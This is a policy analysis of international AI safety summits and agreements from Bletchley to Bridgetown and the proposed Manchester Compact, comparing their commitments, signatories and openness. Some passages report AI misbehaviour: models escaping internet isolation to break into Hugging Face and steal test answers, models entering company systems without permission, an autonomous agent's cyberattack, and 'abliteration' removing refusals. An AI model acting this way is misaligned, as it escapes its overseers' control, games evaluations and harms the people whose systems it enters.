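Macron announced on 9 November 2026 that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities. According to the post that Stanciuc reproduced, these were evaluating the risks of the most advanced models independently and publicly, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and making developers take responsibility. The agreed text covers all three, but more narrowly than his summary does, and it sets no deadlines.

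The clause on shutdown is the firmest. Developers "commit to implement" mechanisms for stopping a model during training and internal use as well as after release. Including internal use is a real gain, since a company's staff may use a powerful model long before the public does. But the clause gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, so a company could argue that a tool for limiting a model is enough. A larger gap is that the developers did not agree when to use these mechanisms, so a company could build them, never use them, and still comply fully.

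The phrase "within their control" also leaves out most uses of open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of these models and run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot switch them off. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, both signatories, have released models this way. The developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from such models, including by "abliteration", a technique that disables a model's tendency to refuse requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open weights for research, but they did not say how they would do this while addressing the danger.

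Developers promise outright to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The reference to existing practices may be the most limiting condition, because a company that has never let an outsider test its models could say that continuing to refuse is consistent with its existing practice. "Support" might also mean either weeks of access to an unreleased model or just an account on the public website.

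In a separate, stricter-sounding clause, all signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. Developers in countries with demanding rules must already comply with them, and there is nothing to comply with where authorities have not set or recognised a standard. It is unclear which authority Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have in mind, because their home government did not sign.

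The signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This is potentially the most useful promise in the Call for an outsider, since standard formats would let people compare companies' results, and anyone can see whether a repository exists. The text does not specify who will build or pay for the repository. It also doesn't require any particular contents, saying only that the repository "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. Nobody has defined "sensitive", and presumably each signatory will decide for itself. A finding that a model can help with a biological weapon is what the public most needs to know about, but a company or government is more likely to withhold it than a finding that the model cannot help. If signatories publish only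 the reassuring findings, the repository could make frontier models look safer than they are.

In the heading on incidents, the signatories "are committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. The paragraph beneath it is weaker. There they "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, so that everyone classifies incidents the same way and shares timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control. They will also explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The information would pass between companies and governments, among governments, or among companies, and the text does not mention sharing it with the public. The text sensibly includes "precursor signals of serious harm", since people can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident. But it sets no maximum delay for a report, so a company could take three months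 to tell a government and still call its report timely.

The promise on whistleblower channels is clearer. Policy makers "commit to offer" secure and confidential ways for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks, without fear of legal or professional retaliation. A citizen can check whether a signatory government has opened such a channel and whether its law protects people who use it, even though the reports stay secret. The promise is weaker for staff of the largest American companies, because they work mostly in the United States, whose government did not make it. For them, the Call contains only the developers' recognition that internal governance should include reporting lines that protect researchers.

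Policy makers also recognise the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but they do not say who should pay. The stated purposes of such laws are to protect victims and give companies legal certainty.

The wording of the Call differs slightly between official websites. The Élysée and the Dutch government list verification among the areas where the participants agreed that results were urgent. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word. The Canadian page went up about an hour before the French one, so it may reproduce a late draft from before the word was added. The practical difference is small, because no version includes verification in the commitments that follow.

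### Does the Call lack teeth?

CeSIA said that the Call lacks teeth and has no shared risk limits, Stanciuc reported the next day. In its commentary on New Delhi, CeSIA proposes an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which draws up safety standards for nuclear power and sends missions to evaluate and inspect. CeSIA accepts that a data centre is different from a reactor but thinks some of the IAEA's methods would work for AI. Such an agency could set common red lines and verify that countries and companies respect them. Without one, CeSIA expects the world to rely on voluntary principles that people will abandon, get around or ignore.

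By that standard the objection is correct. The Call names no capability or event at which every developer must stop, and it provides for no inspector or penalty. The clearest example is the shutdown clause, in which companies promised in Paris to have a means of stopping but set no threshold for using it. In Seoul, they had promised to stop at a threshold, but one they chose themselves. The Call cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork for cooperation, but its signatories did not take the obvious next step of connecting the shutdown clause to the Seoul thresholds.

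A supporter of the Call could reply that shared limits need shared measurements. If two laboratories test for the same dangerous capability in different ways, a common limit means little, and each company can pick the test that its model passes. Agreeing on evaluation methods first, as the Call's first commitment requires, is the slower route but probably the more honest one. The Seoul governments tried to begin with the thresholds, and the Paris statement nine months later contained no substantial safety commitments at all. (The change of American government and France's interest in investment probably had more to do with that than any flaw in the method.)

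Company signatures are also useful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would probably have refused a text with hard limits that Google and Meta remained free to exceed. Because they signed this one, a legislator who drafts a shutdown requirement can point out that they have already accepted the principle. Some of the people most worried about AI seem to have reached a similar view. Bengio's organisation LawZero and the safety group SaferAI both signed, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. They may well agree with CeSIA that the text is inadequate but have decided that signing was still better than refusing.

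This reply explains the missing limits reasonably well, but not the missing dates. The signatories could have set a month for the first version of the evaluation framework, or for the opening of the repository, without accepting any limit on what they build. Companies will sometimes agree to a date, as they did at Seoul for their safety frameworks.

### Who did not sign

Counts of signatories go out of date quickly, because hosts keep some texts open and add names.

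| Text | Date of count | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 57 or 61 states and other bodies |
| Call for Control | 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission |
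| Paris Call | 9 November 2026, Canadian list | 6 states, 10 companies, 4 civil society groups |
| Paris Call | 10 November 2026, Dutch list | 9 states, 9 companies |
| Paris Call | About 20 November 2026, UN envoy's count | 17 states, 10 developers |

China, which had not joined the Seoul Declaration, did not sign the ministerial statement either. The British government said it looked forward to "continued engagement with China" but did not say why China had not signed. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, had signed the company commitments the day before, so for a time it had publicly promised more about thresholds than the Chinese government had.

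The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the final statement of the February 2025 Paris summit, on "inclusive and sustainable artificial intelligence for people and the planet". According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the harder questions of national security. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that signed, while Tasioulas and colleagues counted 57 states and bodies.

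The American reasons are less certain, because the evidence is mostly reports of what officials disliked. CSIS mentions the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. EPC lists existential risk, the environment and a role for the UN. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls a Times report that the United States had wanted all three of those kept out. These accounts are compatible, and Vice-President JD Vance indicated the mood when he told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety".

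Britain complained that the statement had too little on security, whereas the Americans seem to have objected to its other content. A short text on national security alone might have suited both. Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar argument, that a narrow focus on the most advanced models would make American support easier to get. The Paris Call was a fair test of this idea. It is mostly about security, with nothing on diversity or the environment, and the Treasury Secretary joined the discussion, but the United States still did not sign. Perhaps the references to the UN and to regulation put it off, or perhaps the administration does not want any multilateral text on frontier AI.

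Four other Bletchley signatories, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, also did not sign in February 2025, according to Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. A missing signature is weaker evidence of opposition than a public refusal, since a delegation may have lacked its government's authority to sign.

Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries as signatories to the Call for Control on 22 September in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, one more than the Finnish list of the previous day. Another country may have joined overnight, or she may have counted Finland twice because both its president and its prime minister signed. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of its article *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France may have held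 back in favour of its own text, and Britain may have done so because its prime minister was already talking about a global agreement under his G20 presidency, but these motives are guesses.

Of the six states on the Canadian list of 9 November, only France had not already signed the Call for Control. The summit thus began with the other five, which had asked for mandatory testing in September and now accepted testing "where appropriate". The Dutch list of 10 November added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, none of which had signed in September. Germany and Spain had signed in September but were on neither November list.

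The Paris Call has narrower company support than it appears to have. Synthesia makes video avatars and Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators, so neither is an obvious source of the risks that the Call describes. Only five of the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments were on the lists of 9 and 10 November: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, which were not on the lists, have promised to set thresholds for their models but have not joined the Call's promise to build a way of shutting them down.

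## How later meetings take up earlier promises

A later summit follows up on an earlier promise only when it reports whether the signatories have kept it, extends it with a date or a firmer duty, or openly drops it. Openly dropping a promise may look like failure, but it lets everyone else stop waiting for it. More often, later texts stop mentioning the promise.

The hosts of the Seoul summit planned to ask "a limited number of participants" in the leaders' session to explain how they were fulfilling their Bletchley promises, including on model safety, according to the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). This was a modest check, since the hosts chose who would answer and the participants reported on themselves. But it came only six months after Bletchley and put earlier promises on the agenda, which most later hosts did not do.

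Two promises from Bletchley and Seoul are still active, though to different degrees. A third, probably the most important for catastrophic risk, seems to have lapsed.

### The International AI Safety Report

The best-kept promise of the series is the one governments made at Bletchley to back a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI, led by Bengio. His team published an interim version before Seoul, where ministers resolved to support future reports and looked forward to the next one in time for Paris, according to the UK government. The first full report came out in January 2025, before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. Every summit since Bletchley has therefore had a new edition to discuss.

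The scientists finished the new report in time for the Paris summit, but the ministers they had written it for mostly discussed other subjects. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room. People who wanted to present work on emerging security threats or on companies' safety frameworks had to do so at events that participating organisations had hastily arranged in hotels around the city.

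The report now overlaps with a newer publication, the UN panel's annual summary. The two can complement each other, because the older report concentrates on risks from advanced AI and the UN panel has a wider brief. But a future host could easily use the overlap as a reason to discontinue the older report. If that happens, the host should at least announce it and state which of the report's subjects the UN panel will take over.

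### The network of safety institutes

In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network was meant to help the institutes make sense of each other's test results. If British and Singaporean testers reach different conclusions about the same model, neither government can safely rely on the other's results until they find out whether the model, the test or the testers caused the difference.

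The United States chaired the network at the time of the Paris summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that the network could help extend British and American testing work to allied countries. The network has survived the change of American government, but its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, no longer includes "safety" or "institutes".

The name change may be mostly cosmetic. The institutes already measured and evaluated models, and a technical name is probably easier to defend in Washington than one with "safety" in it. But a network that exists to measure models need not have a view on what should happen when a model does badly. Governments in Seoul wanted both measurements and an agreed threshold for concern, and only measurement has a permanent body responsible for it.

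Another weakness of the network is that China, which has its own testing hubs in Beijing and Shanghai, was not a founding member. Even in the countries that have institutes, the institutes alone may not be enough. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised in August 2026 generally agreed that independent evaluators are needed as well. That is a sensible extension of the Seoul idea, since an institute is part of a government that may also want its country's AI companies to do well.

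### The missing risk thresholds

The Seoul ministers made more progress on thresholds than the vague wording of their promise suggests. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on where risks become severe.

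The ministers had named the dangers but still had to define the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Suppose one model saves a trained biologist a few days of reading, while another gets a novice through every step of growing a pathogen. Presumably only the second kind of help should stop a release. A shared threshold would have to specify where between them the line falls and which test shows that a model has crossed it. Governments were to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit.

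The Paris summit produced nothing on the thresholds promised earlier, and its final statement contained no substantial safety commitments. Britain complained that the statement did too little on national security. This complaint may have been partly about thresholds, but Britain's spokesperson did not mention them.

The New Delhi summit did not revive the idea either. Its declaration listed several voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). At the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres named "red lines" as one of his four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. A red line is close to what the Seoul ministers had in mind, but Guterres was setting out his own priorities and could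 not report on the ministers' behalf. The Paris Call of November 2026 left out shared limits.

Twenty-seven governments and the EU made a promise with a deadline of February 2025, and they do not appear to have reported on it, renewed it or withdrawn it. Officials may have found that they needed common tests before they could agree on a common limit, and passed the problem to the network of institutes. That would be a reasonable decision, but they could have announced it in one paragraph of any later text.

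### From safety to action to impact

The promise on thresholds received less attention as the summits changed theme. France's "action" summit expanded the focus to innovation and economic opportunity. India organised its "impact" summit around people, planet and progress. Only one of its seven working groups dealt with safety and reliability, according to Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit*. The others covered subjects such as skills, scientific research and access to resources.

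Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the wider agenda diluted the work on catastrophic risk. He wrote that the Paris organisers had "excised" discussions of risk rather than just deprioritised them, and that delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. He found the discussion of current harms muted too, which weakens a possible defence that Paris simply turned to harms people already suffer.

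He advised campaigners not to steer the New Delhi summit back towards Bletchley's aims, because he thought a meeting that tried to cover extreme risks, economic growth and social inclusion together would confuse all three and produce weak texts. He wanted separate talks on the most advanced models, with technical and security experts closely involved.

The case for widening is about who gets to take part. Guterres told the New Delhi summit that a few wealthy countries or billionaires could not decide AI's future, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). Eighty-six countries signed the declaration there, about three times as many as at Bletchley. They included the United States and China, which had not both signed the same text in the series since 2023. China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, and the United States did not sign the Paris statement. *The Annual AI Governance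 Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), also describes progress in the series, from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured, recurring process.

The 86 countries signed a declaration that critics called too generic to protect the public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was less critical and called the commitments "not completely inconsequential", according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). He thought the most important thing was that there were any commitments at all. That is a fair argument for continuing the summits, but it is a low standard for the fourth one.

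On catastrophic risk, the dilution argument seems stronger. The wider summits included more countries in the discussions, but the one promise that would have required governments to agree on a limit disappeared. The new theme may not have caused this, since the Trump administration would probably have resisted shared thresholds whatever the theme. But France and India could each have put the promise on the agenda as host, and neither seems to have done so.

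Governments seriously returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026, but outside the summit series, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended.

### From the Security Council to the Élysée

By mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown in frontier AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had also said that development needed to slow. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced his company from the idea, and Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

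A reporter asked Guterres whether the UN General Assembly, which would bring world leaders to New York the following week, was the perfect opportunity for a summit on AI. He said there was not enough time to prepare one, but he thought "a serious international summit" made full sense at the right moment, provided that companies, scientists and civil society took part as well as governments.

France could act faster because it held the presidency of the Security Council that month. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting on 23 September. According to 谭, he said that AI's capabilities should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks, and urged countries to write rules together within the UN.

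Xinhua summarised more specific requests from the invited speakers. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He also asked for secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share warnings, and for common standards for measuring capabilities.

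Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, along with common tests for misuse and loss of control. Clement Delangue described a July cyberattack on his company, Hugging Face, that involved an autonomous AI agent. Among other things, he suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Outsiders could then study how an attack unfolded without relying on the developer's summary.

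The Council meeting produced speeches but no commitments, so later hosts had no formal promise to take up. France continued the discussion less than seven weeks after Barrot chaired the Council, when Macron brought leaders and executives together at the Élysée. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the resulting Paris Call.

The Call is weaker than the speakers' proposals. It keeps incident reporting and common evaluation methods, though in cautious language. It omits Altman's condition that companies need strong evidence of safety before they build a system, as well as Amodei's systems for verifying commitments, and it has nothing as demanding as compulsory sharing of agent traces. An executive can easily propose a strict rule to the Security Council because nobody there will ask him to sign it that day. At the Élysée, executives were asked to sign while several of their competitors were not signing.

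Barrot had asked for rules made within the UN, but Macron's meeting was by invitation. The next summit, two weeks later, brought the subject back to the UN.

### Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The UN's envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the summit would build on the momentum of the General Assembly, where 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. According to Global Issues, he linked it to two texts from earlier that autumn, the Call for Control and the Paris Call. Norway and Finland had launched the Call for Control in September, and by the summit its signatories had grown from 20 states to 32 states and the European Commission. Support for the Paris Call was also growing. In a video message to the summit, Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported it, and argued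 that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets.

The organisers had little time, which may be one reason they planned calls to action and pledges instead of a negotiated outcome. Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) told Barbadians about the meeting on 31 October, about three weeks beforehand. Getting governments to agree a text in that time would have been very hard, and a failed negotiation would have been worse than none. But without a negotiation, no government had to accept or reject specific wording, so nobody learned where the disagreements were.

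The guest list suggests that the largest powers gave Bridgetown lower priority than Paris. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, after sending its Treasury Secretary to the Élysée discussion, and the UN expected experts from China. Norway and Finland sent ministers. AI executives, heads of safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel were also due to attend, some online.

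#### What the summit left out, and what it asked for

The discussions were not to cover military uses of AI, which the General Assembly had also excluded from its panel and Dialogue. This exclusion probably makes it easier for countries with large armed forces to attend. But according to allAfrica, Guterres warned in his own remarks that two countries and a limited number of companies had the capacity to weaponise AI, and he said it was "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill.

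The boundary between civilian and military uses is hard to maintain for frontier AI. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a hospital fix them, a criminal exploit them or a military cyber unit save them for later use. A framework limited to civilian uses could regulate the hospital and the criminal but not the military unit, even if all three use the same model.

Most of the summit was about the gap between countries that can test AI and countries that cannot. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. Linguistic diversity matters for safety because testers who work only in English will not notice if a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in a Caribbean creole.

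The summit's outcome text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, calls on governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reported that participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. A country needs computing power to test a model for itself, but it can use the same chips to build AI products, and many of the governments present wanted to do both. Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

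Whether the Bridgetown summit followed up on the Call for Control is partly a matter of interpretation. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Mottley reported that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. This appeal takes up the Call's main idea but falls short of the mandatory testing the Call had asked for two months earlier.

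#### A framework within a year

Guterres made a larger request at the summit, asking UN member states to draw up, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards and basic transparency requirements. Independent evaluators would examine advanced models, and poorer countries would get help implementing the measures.

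At the close of the summit, Guterres used softer wording, telling reporters that "we are issuing a call from Bridgetown" for states to "begin discussions" on the framework. Anyone checking progress in November 2027 should expect a finished framework under the first wording, but a single meeting about it would satisfy the second. The one-year deadline may be Guterres's own, and the softer request may be what he thought the summit as a whole could support.

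Countries could use the framework to build their own national systems for AI safety, but Gill had already explained that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. A government without specialists could, for instance, adopt a common testing method and a standard form for reporting incidents, and write them into its own law or its contracts with AI companies. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the United States' standards agency published in 2023, is similar in name and legal force.

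This description makes the proposal easier to accept, but it is hard to reconcile with the independent oversight that Guterres wants. An overseer needs access to models and some consequence for a company that refuses it. If the framework creates neither, each country must rely on its own law, and a small country has little power over a company on another continent. Mottley's idea of making a shutdown right a condition of sale would give Barbados some leverage, but only if the company wanted the sale more than it disliked the condition. Small countries would have a better chance if many of them made the same demand together, and a common framework could help them do that.

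In a report carried by The Express Tribune, AFP called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. That is probably true of a binding treaty in the next year, but less true of a voluntary framework, which could begin without either country. A more immediate problem is that Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor had not been chosen when he spoke. He said he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly is necessary for humanity to "maintain control of our world", but the new Secretary-General can choose other priorities. The second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, is the obvious place to continue, because its co-chairs already have to look for common understandings among governments.

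### The Manchester Compact

Britain has a competing or complementary plan, depending on how it handles the next year. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the day before the Security Council meeting that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted Britain to act as an honest broker for a global agreement. On 30 November he named the plan and gave some details of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament who question the prime minister.

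*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for the Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The last, broader guardrail is that the public should be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

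Burnham gave a new reason for urgency, saying that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement and that AI could then improve itself in ways people did not fully understand and might not be able to control. He asked the AI Security Institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which the government suspected AI tools had enabled, made the subject harder for British politicians to postpone.

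Most of the Compact's ingredients come from the meetings of the previous ten weeks:

| Subject | Security Council speakers, September | Paris Call, November | Bridgetown, November | Manchester Compact, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Common standards; states able to verify commitments | Common evaluation methods; outside testing "where appropriate" | Common approaches to testing; independent evaluation | Independent experts can check developers |
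| Incidents | Common definition and shared reporting | Reporting and early warning, with details still to explore | More openness about serious incidents and near misses | Quick reporting by developers |
| Human control | Strong evidence of safety before building a system | Means of stopping a model | International initiative to keep models under human control | People can see when AI goes wrong and step in |
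| Help for other countries | Wider use of open-source tools | Shared public repository | Investment, shared computing power | Expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Shared risk thresholds | None reported | None | None reported | None so far |

The last row is particularly awkward for Britain. It co-hosted the Seoul summit, where ministers promised to work on thresholds, so it helped to write the promise that would pass to the Compact. Burnham has a chance to return to that promise soon, since the AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards could include a proposed threshold for how much help with a biological weapon makes a model too dangerous to release. Or they could cover only how to measure that help, which would be useful but would leave the question of thresholds from Seoul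 unanswered.

It is also unclear who would join. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Its title means "Coalition of the willing", which is different from a G20 agreement. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could each block a text or insist on weaker wording. A coalition could go ahead without them and ask for more, but, like the Paris Call, it would then lack any promises from the governments with the most influence over frontier AI.

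Britain's domestic policy could make it harder to persuade other governments. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight. The government can argue that common rules would prevent companies from moving to the most lenient country. But other governments may ask why they should accept independent checks on developers that Britain does not yet require by law.

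Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the Manchester summit is due in November 2027, but warns that Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically. Guterres's year also runs out that month. Unless the British and the UN coordinate, officials could spend 2027 negotiating much the same safeguards twice, with the Geneva summit in between. The two groups of negotiators would also be very different. Barbados can help write the UN framework, but it is not a member of the G20, and neither are most of the countries that asked in Bridgetown for the means to test AI themselves.

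## Open, restricted and closed sessions

People who call a summit secretive may mean that they could not attend, that they could not watch, that nobody published a record of the discussion, or that the host announced little about the result. A host can be open in one of these ways and restrictive in another. The UN streamed events from its July 2026 Global Dialogue in Geneva live on UN WebTV. But journalists had to register in advance with supporting documents, and the organisers did not admit unaffiliated individuals, according to a media notice from ITU (2026).

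An open session is one that anyone can watch, in person or by broadcast. A restricted session admits only accredited observers or selected journalists. A closed session admits only invited participants and has no broadcast or full public record. Most summits mix these types, so describing a whole summit as open or closed gives little information about who could observe the bargaining.

Inclusion, meaning whose views the host brings into the discussion, is separate from public access. Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, recalled in the Deccan Herald (2026) that civil society organisations sat in roundtables at Bletchley with ministers and the heads of the largest AI companies. The public could not listen to those discussions. Anyone could watch the Security Council meeting of September 2026, but the four invited speakers were three company heads and a scientist, and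 none represented a trade union or consumer group.

Campaigners need to be included if they want to change a text, but a broadcast or a record is enough for citizens who want to know what their government said. Hosts have often offered one of these when critics were asking for the other.

### What participants and journalists may report

Under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London think tank that devised it, people at a meeting may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. A participant may therefore publish nearly everything except the names, although many people think the rule makes a meeting off the record. Tanner and colleagues followed the rule when they described their July 2026 discussion of AI governance. Readers learn that some participants found the Global Dialogue abstract, but not whether those participants were diplomats, lobbyists or academics.

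Withholding a speaker's name loses little at a think tank seminar, but at a summit the name may be the most important detail. If a newspaper reports that "one government" opposed a shared risk threshold, voters in 28 countries can't tell whether it was their own.

In pool reporting, a few journalists or photographers enter a room too small for the whole press and share their material with the rest. At the February 2025 Paris summit, a pool photographer caught Macron bumping fists with a robot. The picture appears above *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), a commentary from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Pool journalists commonly see only the opening minutes of a meeting, and the hosts ask them to leave before the talks begin.

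A press pool is still more independent than a handout, which the host produces. Stanciuc's report used the French presidency's photograph of the November 2026 Élysée meeting. But the Associated Press had its own photographer at the Security Council, whose picture of Sam Altman speaking appeared with Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Because nobody else has to approve a chair's summary, the host can mention disagreements that a negotiated declaration would leave out. But the host also decides what to omit, and usually reports points without saying who made them. Tennison thought that civil society's influence was visible in the chair's summary from Bletchley, even though few civil society groups attended. She had criticised the summit's guest list, so her judgement is reasonable evidence that the British hosts did not write the summary simply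 to make themselves look good, but a reader who was not in the room still cannot tell what they left out.

### Access to seven meetings

| Meeting | Who could attend | Who could watch | Published record of the discussion | Announced outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | About 100 invited people; a smaller group on day two | Anyone, for the keynote speeches; roundtables and leaders' talks closed | Chair's summary | Bletchley Declaration; statement on safety testing |
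| Seoul, May 2024 | Invited governments and companies; a smaller group for the leaders' session | Not established | Not established | Seoul Declaration; ministerial statement; company commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | Over 1,000 people, mostly by invitation | Anyone, for the main speeches; government talks closed | Speeches; no known record of the government talks | Joint statement |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | The general public, except on the day of the leaders' programme | Not established for the leaders' programme | Working group results; outsiders' notes on some sessions | Delhi Declaration |
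| Security Council, September 2026 | Council members, four invited speakers, accredited press | Anyone | Full transcript and summary, by standing practice | National statements, no agreed text |
| Élysée, November 2026 | About 50 invited people, in Paris and online | Apparently nobody outside | No known minutes; a communiqué | Paris Call |
| Bridgetown, November 2026 | More than 250 delegates | Not established | Hosts' remarks to the press; some participants' own accounts | Bridgetown Call to Action |

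The last column is full, and most of the gaps are in the two before it. Hosts want people to know what they achieved, so they publish outcome texts within hours. They have less reason to publish records of the discussion behind a text, because those may show that a government resisted a clause or that nobody discussed it.

The evidence is weakest for the Seoul summit. The British and South Korean hosts published a programme beforehand and several texts afterwards, but it is uncertain whether the public could watch the sessions live or read a summary of them later. Part of the summit took place online, which would have made it easy either to broadcast the sessions or to restrict them to participants.

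#### The Security Council

The Council meets in public unless it decides otherwise. Five days before the September 2026 meeting, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Altman would brief the Council, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council next week* (2026). Dunya News' *OpenAI's Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council next week* (2026) reported that the spokesperson described the meeting as open. The day before the meeting, a French official named all four speakers and gave their speaking order and said which of them would appear remotely, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

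The Council's records are also better than any summit host's. After its debate on AI in September 2025, the United Nations (2025) published a transcript that includes the president's procedural remarks. It also gives the reference number of the concept paper that South Korea had circulated beforehand, so readers can look up what the organiser wanted members to discuss. The United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)* provides a shorter summary of what the delegations said. Readers can compare Britain's position on AI in 2025 with its position in 2026 using official sources that name the speakers, which isn't possible for the Bletchley roundtables.

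But even when a meeting is fully open, the public learns only what the speakers choose to say. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, an article published by Le Grand Continent (Puel, 2026), Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the 2026 meeting for France, explained why he called it. OpenAI models had got past the protections meant to isolate them from the internet and broken into Hugging Face's platform between 9 and 13 July to steal the answers to a test. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every such incident. Anyone could watch the Council question the companies' record, but neither the viewers nor the ministers knew how complete that record was.

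The Council also does much of its bargaining in closed informal consultations, which leave no official record. Its September meeting needed no visible bargaining because France was not asking members to adopt a text.

#### The Élysée and Bridgetown

The public had little warning of the Élysée meeting. Three days before it, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited practitioners, researchers and people from industry. Intelligence Online is a subscription newsletter, so most French citizens probably didn't hear about the meeting until it was over.

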